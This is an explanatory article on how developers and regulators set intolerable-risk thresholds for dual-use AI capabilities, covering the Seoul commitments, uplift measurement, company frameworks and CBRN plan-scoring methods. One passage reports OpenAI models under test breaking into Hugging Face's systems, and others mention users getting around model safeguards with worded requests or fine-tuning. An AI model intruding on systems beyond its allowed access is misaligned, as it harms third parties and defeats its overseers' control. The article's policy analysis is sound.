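# Setting intolerable-risk thresholds for dual-use AI capabilities

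## What an intolerable-risk threshold is

An intolerable-risk threshold is the level at which a severe risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model becomes unacceptable unless adequately reduced. A developer or regulator sets the level in advance and tests the model against it. If the model exceeds that level, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Aviation and nuclear regulators have worked in a similar way for decades, but the practice is new in AI. There it applies to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. It mostly concerns rare, very large-scale harms, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

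### The Seoul commitments

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the effort to set such thresholds for AI from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted. On its opening day, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish, before the next summit in France in early 2025, a safety framework explaining how it measures its models' risks and what it will do about them. The official page for the commitments, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul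 Summit 2024* (2024), records organisations that joined later, up to 7 February 2025.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government where appropriate. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. It then assesses whether a model has breached a threshold and how close it has come. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

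The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" means that a model can have a dangerous ability and still count as tolerable, provided that its safeguards work. Deciding whether a model is tolerable therefore requires separate judgments about the model and its safeguards, and a company can get either wrong.

The commitments end with the requirement that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, says that to meet this requirement, a threshold must be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a given model has crossed it. A threshold defined only as "serious" help to an attacker may not meet this demanding standard, because two careful evaluators could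 disagree about the same test results.

Twenty-seven nations also agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Raman and colleagues think that companies should not set these thresholds alone, because appetite for risk differs between sectors, institutions and countries, and damage a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

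### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The Seoul text does not specify what a threshold should measure. It mentions model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and deployment contexts as possible components. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between risk, capability and compute thresholds.

In most of the literature, risk means the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity. A failure that would kill hundreds of people may be acceptable if it is rare enough, and a small harm may be unacceptable if it happens every day. A risk threshold therefore specifies both likelihood and severity. In United States aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the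 public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Under a template from Koessler and colleagues, a risk threshold for AI might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage not rise by more than Y percentage points. Such a threshold directly addresses what the public cares about. It also allows comparison across very different dangers, because deaths or dollars can measure the harm from both a cyberattack and a biological weapon. But it requires an estimate of likelihood, and such estimates for AI are highly unreliable. A company that must stay below the threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Legislators have so far found severity easier to specify than likelihood. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, sets numbers only for severity,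 counting a risk as catastrophic if it could "plausibly contribute" to an event that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, for instance, set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The main attraction of such thresholds is that evaluators can test for abilities before release. But harm also depends on other factors. Koessler and colleagues point to the number of malicious actors, their skill and willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. If nobody dangerous can get access to a model, or if defences have improved, the same test score corresponds to less risk, and a company that ignores this may set its threshold too strictly. It may also unknowingly accept far more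 danger in one field than in another, since skill at hacking and skill at biology have no common unit.

Compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, are further removed still. The European Union's AI Act uses a line of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for their providers. A 2023 United States executive order set 10<sup>26</sup> as the trigger for reporting to the government, until it was rescinded in January 2025. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. Raman and colleagues note that better data, a different architecture or more efficient algorithms can raise a model's abilities without more compute. There is also no settled way to count the operations for every type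 of system.

Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter to pick out models worth a closer look, and capability thresholds to trigger most decisions about safeguards. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set the capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the routes from an ability to a harm to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that amount, and put the capability threshold there. They would also let risk estimates inform decisions directly, but not settle them, and would give these estimates more weight if they became more reliable.

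The balance has changed little since June 2024. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still describe the thresholds in use as largely qualitative, capability-based or both. They also object to treating capability and risk as interchangeable measures. They argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm arises only when someone willing to misuse a capability can use it against a vulnerable target.

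### Dual use, baseline and uplift

Most dangerous AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves both legitimate work and serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines but might also help terrorists develop toxins. Banning such capabilities outright would be simpler than setting thresholds, but it would also prevent their legitimate use. A developer setting a threshold therefore has to decide how much of a capability is too much, and a low threshold gives up some of the legitimate use.

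Much of what a model can tell a would-be attacker is already in libraries and on the internet, so the model's contribution has to be measured against a baseline, which is what the same person could achieve without the model. The improvement over that baseline is called uplift.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A novice draws up a plan for a complicated task using internet search alone, and expert graders give the plan 30 points out of 100. With the model as well as internet search, the novice scores 45. The baseline is 30. The uplift is 45 − 30 = 15 percentage points, or, stated as a ratio, 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 times the baseline. (A real study compares groups of people, since one person's two attempts would prove very little.)

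Stating uplift as a ratio rather than as a difference in points can change the verdict on a model. A rise from 4 points to 8 doubles the score but adds only 4 points, and the plan is still poor. A rise from 60 to 75 adds 15 points, as in the example, but multiplies the score by only 1.25. A rule against doubling the score would stop the model only in the first case, while a rule against gains of 10 points or more would stop it only in the second.

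The baseline the model is compared with matters just as much. It is usually internet search, which Raman and colleagues consider appropriate for attackers with little training, who are the most numerous. For skilled attackers, they suggest comparing the model with specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open internet.

Raman and colleagues are warier of using other AI models as the only baseline. Suppose developers release four models in succession, each raising the novice's score by 5 points over the previous model. Each release looks minor compared with the one before, but together they raise the score from 30 points to 50. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and worry about it most for open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and cannot withdraw them afterwards. One way to prevent this is to tie the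 baseline to a date, as Anthropic's October 2024 policy did by referring to the information available on the web in about 2023.

A dated baseline is also difficult to measure, because people who have not used AI are becoming harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as the technology spreads into ordinary work. They suggest that evaluators may then have to recruit participants and control which tools they use in order to estimate uplift.

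### The Berkeley recommendations

In February 2025, Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour, Evan R. Murphy, Krystal Jackson and Jessica Newman of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published proposals that are among the more detailed attempts to turn the Seoul promise into something an evaluator could apply. A first draft, which appeared in November 2024 after a roundtable with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, dealt only with capabilities that malicious users could exploit. After a workshop in December, they widened the scope considerably because they thought harm might be more likely to build up through the everyday use of AI in critical fields than to arrive in a single disaster.

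Their definition of intolerable risk reflects the change. It covers risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, as well as inequality, economic loss, and unwelcome changes in values and social norms. These may result from deliberate misuse, a system failure, an unintended chain of events, or failures that trigger one another. They list eight categories of intolerable risk: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption.

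One kind of threshold may not work for all eight risks. The paper acknowledges that strict capability thresholds suit risks for which good uplift studies or other closely related measurements exist, and it gives CBRN weapons as an example. For misinformation, it says thresholds are likely to depend on where and how people use the model, and to lead to limits on particular uses more often than to a halt in development. A threshold based on testing is most plausible for the dual-use capabilities on the list, which are those in weapons and cyber operations.

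The authors ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds. They argue that evidence is scarce and that policy has to prevent the harms in question before they occur. Waiting for reliable estimates would in practice mean having no threshold, so it is better to set a cautious one now and revise it later. A cautious threshold would also restrict legitimate uses of a dual-use capability. The authors answer that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, and that regulators should weigh risks against benefits below that level. This may not persuade everyone. Koessler and colleagues treat weighing harms and benefits as part of deciding what level of risk is unacceptable, and on that view one cannot call a risk intolerable before doing the weighing.

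Raman and colleagues set the threshold using three levels of increased risk. A "detectable" increase is one that a sensitive test can pick up. This alone should not make a risk intolerable, because a large enough study can find a statistically significant effect that is very small, and because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. A detectable increase should instead prompt more testing and early work on safeguards. They define a "substantial" increase as "something greater than detectable", which is vague, but for CBRN tests they give provisional numbers, including a gain of 25 percentage points. By that figure, the novice who went from 30 to 45 received less than substantial help. In the same CBRN discussion, a "severe" increase is one that brings a non-expert up to the level of a human expert.

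The paper recommends setting the intolerable-risk threshold at about the "substantial" level, to leave some margin before the "severe" level. It is not quite consistent on this, because a footnote equates "substantial" increases with a "critical" level of risk and places that level distinctly below the intolerable one. Most likely, "substantial" marks the point at which a developer should act and "severe" describes the feared outcome, but the paper does not say so explicitly, and a regulator who adopted these levels would have to resolve the inconsistency.

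The authors describe their work as a template and starting point for others and say they do not draw red lines for intolerable outcomes. They do recommend a threshold in words for each of the eight categories. A model crosses the one for CBRN weapons when it gives substantially more useful support with information, planning and execution than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. Their examples of more exact thresholds leave some numbers unspecified. One covers AI research that speeds up machine learning development by "y%", with a corresponding "z%" rise in the likelihood of losing control of a system. The authors leave these values to governments, developers and outside experts.

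## Why thresholds are written in words, and what the wording leaves open

The Berkeley paper leaves the numbers in some of its thresholds for others to fill in, and so far nobody has done so convincingly. A regulator could easily declare that no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than one in 10,000, but evaluators would have no reliable way to tell whether a model complied. Developers have therefore mostly described the abilities they fear in ordinary language, which leaves a good deal to the judgement of whoever applies those descriptions.

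### Why nobody can supply the likelihood

The simplest way to estimate how often something happens is to count past cases. Catastrophes are too rare for this, and a record without any is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly probability is p and years are independent, the chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would make the observed run less than 5% likely. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only values above about 53%, because 0.47<sup>4</sup> is roughly 0.05. On their own, they do not show that the yearly risk is below one in two. Showing by counting alone that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

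Older industries have more data for estimating risk. Airlines log millions of flight-hours a year, and engineers can run an engine part until it fails. Raman and colleagues describe how the United States regulator of medical devices uses clinical trials to help estimate risk, combining the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that it harms the patient and the number of patients exposed. Nobody can run a similar trial for a catastrophe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, while some of the harms feared from AI may be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to try again.

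Even a long record would soon go out of date because attackers, unlike worn machine parts, adapt to obstacles. An attacker who finds one route blocked may try another, or move to a different model. In early 2025 Raman and colleagues considered virtually all safeguards on models inadequate or unreliable, since users could get around them with cleverly worded requests or remove them by further training. Stelling and colleagues point out that the danger can also grow while the model stays the same, for instance when outsiders build better software around it.

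Without a record of past attacks, an analyst can break an attack into stages, estimate the chance of success at each and multiply. Suppose an attack has five stages, and specialists can say only that each succeeds between 10% and 50% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds once in 100,000 attempts if every stage is at the low end, and about once in 32 if every stage is at the high end. These results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, although the range for each stage spans only a factor of five. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller. But the same few specialists often judge all the stages, and someone who overestimates the chance of success at one stage may well overestimate it at the others.

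The risk of a laboratory accident is easier to estimate than the risk of AI misuse, because no attacker chooses the time and method, but estimates still vary widely. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy specialising in biological risks, produced a contested estimate that an accidental laboratory release would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, a 23-fold range. If a government had decided to tolerate one such pandemic in 1,000 years, the laboratories would exceed that limit at one end of the range and fall well within it at the other. An AI developer would have to estimate how many people want to cause a pandemic, how many of them would use its model, and how much further they would get with its help.

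Cybercrime is common enough to count, but its current cost is also uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, partly because the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. An analyst estimating how much harm a new model would add must still start from a total that could be off by a factor of several.

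Researchers have not agreed on how to resolve these difficulties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. It also describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what such a system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with.

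### The case for words

A threshold that describes a feared ability avoids the weakest part of the risk calculation, which is estimating likelihood. Raman and colleagues observe that capability thresholds do not carry the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates, though they still take the size of the harm into account. Setting such a threshold still requires a judgement about likelihood. A company that sets its threshold at help for novices rather than experts has presumably decided that novices are numerous or dangerous enough to matter, but it has not had to defend a numerical estimate.

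A number can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. If a panel's estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in 30, readers learn less from a published figure of 0.2% than from the range, and they may end up debating whether a new model has raised it to 0.3%. Raman and colleagues expect that numerical estimates for rare catastrophes will often give a very broad plausible range and no clear line. They recommend keeping the estimates and supplementing them with qualitative assessments of impact.

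A threshold written in words can also cover routes to harm that nobody has thought of yet. A threshold of a 60% score on a given set of tasks does not cover an attacker who uses the model for a task outside the set. OpenAI's highest cyber tier avoids this problem because one of its two conditions is that a model can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model could meet this with a method that did not exist when OpenAI wrote the condition.

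The same breadth makes such a condition hard to apply, since evaluators may disagree over which strategies are novel. But Stelling and colleagues criticize vague terms like "severe" and "acceptable", which come without measurable conditions, more than the use of words itself, and they would accept either quantitative or qualitative conditions. An evaluator can check "without human intervention" by watching whether anyone intervenes in a test, even though the phrase contains no number, but has nothing comparable to look for with "severe scale". A company could therefore make many of its thresholds easier to apply without first working out how to estimate likelihood.

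### What the three companies have written

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The table paraphrases the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyber operations. The cyber column follows the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

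| Framework | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables novices to create known threats | Removes existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws and their exploitation |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
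| Anthropic, February 2026 | Lower threshold: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known weapons. Higher threshold: significant help with novel weapons | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift for attackers with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

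The companies' biological thresholds are similar. Each company worries about helping people who could not manage the task alone, and uses an adjective or adverb to say how much help is too much. A skilled evaluator who applied OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's lower threshold to the same results might usually reach the same verdict.

In cyber, the companies measure different things. Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's tiers as capability-based, because they depend on what the model can do, and DeepMind's threshold as outcome-based, because it depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model can automate an entire intrusion, but its developer gives access to only a few vetted security firms. The model would meet OpenAI's High threshold but might not meet DeepMind's, because so few people could misuse it. Anterola and colleagues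 still think that OpenAI's High and DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, and that companies could agree on a common threshold at this level. They don't expect such agreement on OpenAI's Critical tier, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, but said that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber skills, but Anterola and colleagues note that no test result would oblige it to add safeguards.

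In April 2026, OpenAI treated its model GPT-5.5 as High in cyber. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed better on the same cyber test but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy did not have one. Someone who compared only the thresholds each company reported crossing would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 was the more dangerous model. A report that a model crossed no threshold can therefore reflect what the policy covers more than what the model can do. This does not show that Anthropic handled its model less carefully, since a company can restrict a model without a written rule that requires it.

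One company may even use more than one definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on legal compliance, says that the company's Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own practice, which sometimes goes beyond the law.

OpenAI's tiers may not last much longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and called for a broader approach that extends beyond it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, which include safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk from a particular system). *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes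 the safety reviews that an OpenAI model must now pass at each stage from training to release. But as of 1 December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework, and the April 2025 wording remains its latest.

### One sentence taken apart

A model reaches OpenAI's High tier for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means only uplift over a baseline counts. This definition is clearer than many in these frameworks, but an evaluator still has to make several decisions to turn it into a test.

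One question the wording leaves open is who the actor is. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could describe a second-year student or a technician with ten years of practical experience. The evaluator must also decide whether the novice works alone, how long they have and how much money they can spend. A model might help the technician only a little, because they already know the routine parts, and help the student a great deal. It might also not help the student at all, because the student cannot tell the model's good advice from its mistakes.

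OpenAI has partly settled the baseline by comparing the model against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Like Anthropic's 2023 date, this keeps the baseline from shifting as new tools appear, but it is hard to reproduce in a study run in 2026 because much of the web a control group would search dates from after 2021. The evaluator must also decide whether the baseline includes asking a knowledgeable friend.

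The task is harder to choose, because volunteers can't be allowed to carry out the real one. Evaluators have to use a safe substitute, such as a written plan, an exam or a harmless laboratory procedure with similar demands. They also have to decide which stages to cover. A model may help a great deal with stage 1 and hardly at all with stage 4. Whether that help "enables" a novice to succeed depends on whether stage 4 was the obstacle.

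The word "meaningful" is also open to interpretation. Raman and colleagues' provisional figure for a substantial increase, 25 percentage points, is one possible reading, but OpenAI has not adopted it. Even with a number, someone must decide whether the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval has to stay below it. If a study finds an uplift of 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 28, the average is under 25 but the upper end is over it. Raman and colleagues mention both comparisons as options, and advise a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold.

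Three kinds of novice, two baselines, three tasks and two readings of "meaningful" combine to give 36 different tests from one sentence, and a model near the threshold would probably pass some and fail others. Anthropic acknowledged the same difficulty in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document describing that model's tests and risks, where it said it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses its lower chemical and biological threshold. More testing may not remove that doubt, because part of it concerns what the threshold means.

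Because the wording can be read in more than one way, it matters who interprets it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level of safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of them belong to the organisation that wants to release the model, so an outsider who reads "meaningful" more strictly has no formal way to insist on that reading.

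### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and governs its own decisions. They took the criteria from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, each with the supporting passages, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so readers can check individual judgements.

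Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. Ideally, according to the paper, a company would state its tolerance as a probability and a severity. It would then choose key risk indicators, such as test scores, and set how strong the safeguards must be when a model reaches a given score. A risk model would explain why that combination keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. If a company doesn't state its tolerance, its choice of safeguards implicitly defines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders have to infer that level.

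A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54% overall. That is three times the median, so a lack of known methods cannot explain all of the shortfall. This composite company would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. The contrast fits the difficulties described above, because a company can follow a bank's example in appointing a risk officer but has no comparable source for an estimate of how likely an AI-enabled attack is.

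Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. SaferAI was also applying a standard close to its own, since Siméon Campos, a co-author, led the proposal from which the criteria come. Readers who doubt that nuclear power is a suitable model for AI will give the totals less weight. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The finding on risk tolerance holds despite these reservations, because anyone can check the twelve documents for a stated probability and severity.

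The wording now also has legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate them, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers may well conclude that a vague promise is safer than an exact one. If so, a law meant to hold developers to their commitments could discourage them from writing commitments that anyone can check.

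### Whether the lines move as models approach them

A company that has promised to act when a model gives "meaningful" help can relax the promise without changing its wording, by expecting more before it calls help meaningful. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, but they can see when a company rewrites its framework. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so as their models grew more capable.

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk. Under the revision, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Part of this change is in how risk is labelled. The release limit in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework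 (Beta)* applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas High now describes the model's ability before safeguards. A capable model with strong safeguards could therefore have qualified for release under either version. The new labels do less to explain the exception for a rival's release, because that release does not make OpenAI's own model less capable of harm.

In the revision, OpenAI also moved political persuasion and manipulation out of the framework, saying it would address them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas and that its list of changes was incomplete. OpenAI called the framework a "living document" that it expects to keep updating. Revision is reasonable when the science is young, but Stelling and colleagues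 found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that without a full record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or backing away from its commitments.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further than removing the unfinished cyber category. It also dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", in a passage quoted by Anterola and colleagues, because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops and the others continue, the dangerous model still arrives, and the careful company has less influence over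 how.

Critics of such conditions reply that every company can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months before the rewrite that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Anterola and colleagues, writing in July 2026, add that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the rest come under pressure to match it. The critics have a point, though Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company achieves less than a pause by all. An unconditional pledge also let outsiders know in advance what the company would do, whereas the new condition requires someone to judge how large a lead is "significant".

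OpenAI's handling of its Astra model suggests that a threshold written in words can still constrain a company. In August 2026, while Astra was in development, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cyber. It tightened its security controls and kept much of the work on the model paused until the computing environments met a stricter standard. In September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. To avoid these restrictions and delays, OpenAI could have argued that Astra's exploits did not cover "all severity levels", or that the systems it defeated were not "critical", but it did not.

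The announcement restated the threshold more loosely than the framework. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement describes one that works without a person "guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help once or twice in a long operation would fit the announcement's description but not the framework's. The announcement also leaves out the requirement that the flaws be of every severity. OpenAI was most likely writing for a general audience, and the looser version would cover more models. But a paraphrase can easily change a threshold's meaning, and the next one could make it cover fewer.

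The rewrite OpenAI announced in August has drawn similar suspicion because of its timing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the company as revising the document while its models approach or cross the thresholds in it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that a framework dating mostly from 2023 no longer fits the systems it is building. The breach happened in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes OpenAI has described so far are stricter, including wider monitoring and a demand for stronger evidence that models behave as intended. Until the new text appears, nobody outside the company can tell whether the thresholds will rise, fall or disappear.

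A company can change a numerical threshold from 25 percentage points to 40 as easily as it can redefine "meaningful", but everyone would see that the threshold had changed and by how much. Stelling and colleagues give this as a reason for stating tolerances explicitly. The benefit depends on whether outsiders can check the measurement as well as read the number.

OpenAI's latest proposal falls short on that second condition. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company called for shared, industry-wide capability thresholds, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number that every developer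 can calculate, but it does not directly measure ability in biology or hacking. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity results, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

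## Scoring accuracy, completeness and probability of success

Evaluators need a score to apply a threshold of 25 percentage points. For biological, chemical and similar weapons, they often get one from a red-team exercise, in which volunteers play the attacker and write a plan that nobody will carry out. Specialists then rate the plans. The uplift is the difference between the ratings of plans written with the model and those written without it.

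### From a written plan to a number

Meta ran such an exercise before releasing its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan, using either internet search alone or both internet search and the model. Specialists scored each plan at four stages for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. Meta combined the stage scores into one and found no significant uplift.

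For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, collected plans from 527 participants with limited training in the relevant science. Technical specialists rated each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and for likelihood of success from 0 to 100%. Operational specialists, such as people with long experience in law enforcement or terrorism research, rated how likely security forces were to stop the plot at each stage and how likely the non-scientific work was to succeed. Both groups also estimated the chances that the whole plan would work. None of the raters knew which participants had used the model.

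Gupta and colleagues told raters to judge each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded, so that a hopeless stage 1 would not lower the rating for stage 2. They also asked raters not to penalize terse notes if the writer could probably have supplied the detail with more time, since a real attacker might have weeks or months. A missing step or crucial detail still lowered the score.

To convert an 11-point rating to a 0 to 100 scale, the evaluator subtracts the lowest possible rating, divides by the range and multiplies by 100. A rating of 7 becomes 70 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 60 on a scale from 1 to 11. Each step is worth 10 points, so a gain of 25 points is two and a half steps. No rater can award half a step, but an average over several raters and many plans can fall between steps.

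An invented example shows what the result might look like for a single stage.

| Average rating for stage 2 | Search only | Search and model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45 | 70 | 25 points |
| Completeness | 30 | 45 | 15 points |
| Probability of success | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

### What each rating captures

Accuracy measures whether the plan's contents are correct. It does not measure what the writer left out, so three correct sentences about a stage that needs thirty could still score well. For completeness, the rater asks whether the plan includes every necessary step and material and is explicit enough to follow. A plan that lists every step but contains one mistake might score 90 for completeness and 85 for accuracy, and still be useless if everything else depends on the faulty step.

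Probability of success is closer to what a regulator wants to know, because the rater has to consider how much each error or omission matters, but it is also the hardest rating to check. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are projections, since nobody can allow a real test of the plans. The rater also has to imagine the person following the plan. A novice may copy a correct instruction from a model but lack the practical skill to carry it out, so raters who agree that the text is correct may still disagree about whether the novice would succeed.

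In AI testing, "accuracy" also commonly means the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model called Beam's results on 408 multiple-choice questions related to chemical weapons, and cautions that higher accuracy on them does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Ten points of accuracy on such a test are not equivalent to ten points of plan accuracy, so a threshold written for one measure cannot be applied to the other.

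Evaluators also have to decide whether to let a high rating make up for a low one. If a stage is rated 90 for accuracy and 30 for completeness, the ordinary average is 60, the geometric mean (the square root of 90 × 30) is about 52, and a rule that counts only the lowest rating gives 30. A score of 30 is probably the best guide of the three if the missing steps are essential, but it is too low if a novice could fill them in from a textbook.

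Pooling stages raises the same problem. If a model adds 40 points at one of four stages and nothing at the others, a simple average shows a gain of 10 points. Someone who saw only the pooled score would not know that the model had helped so much at one stage.

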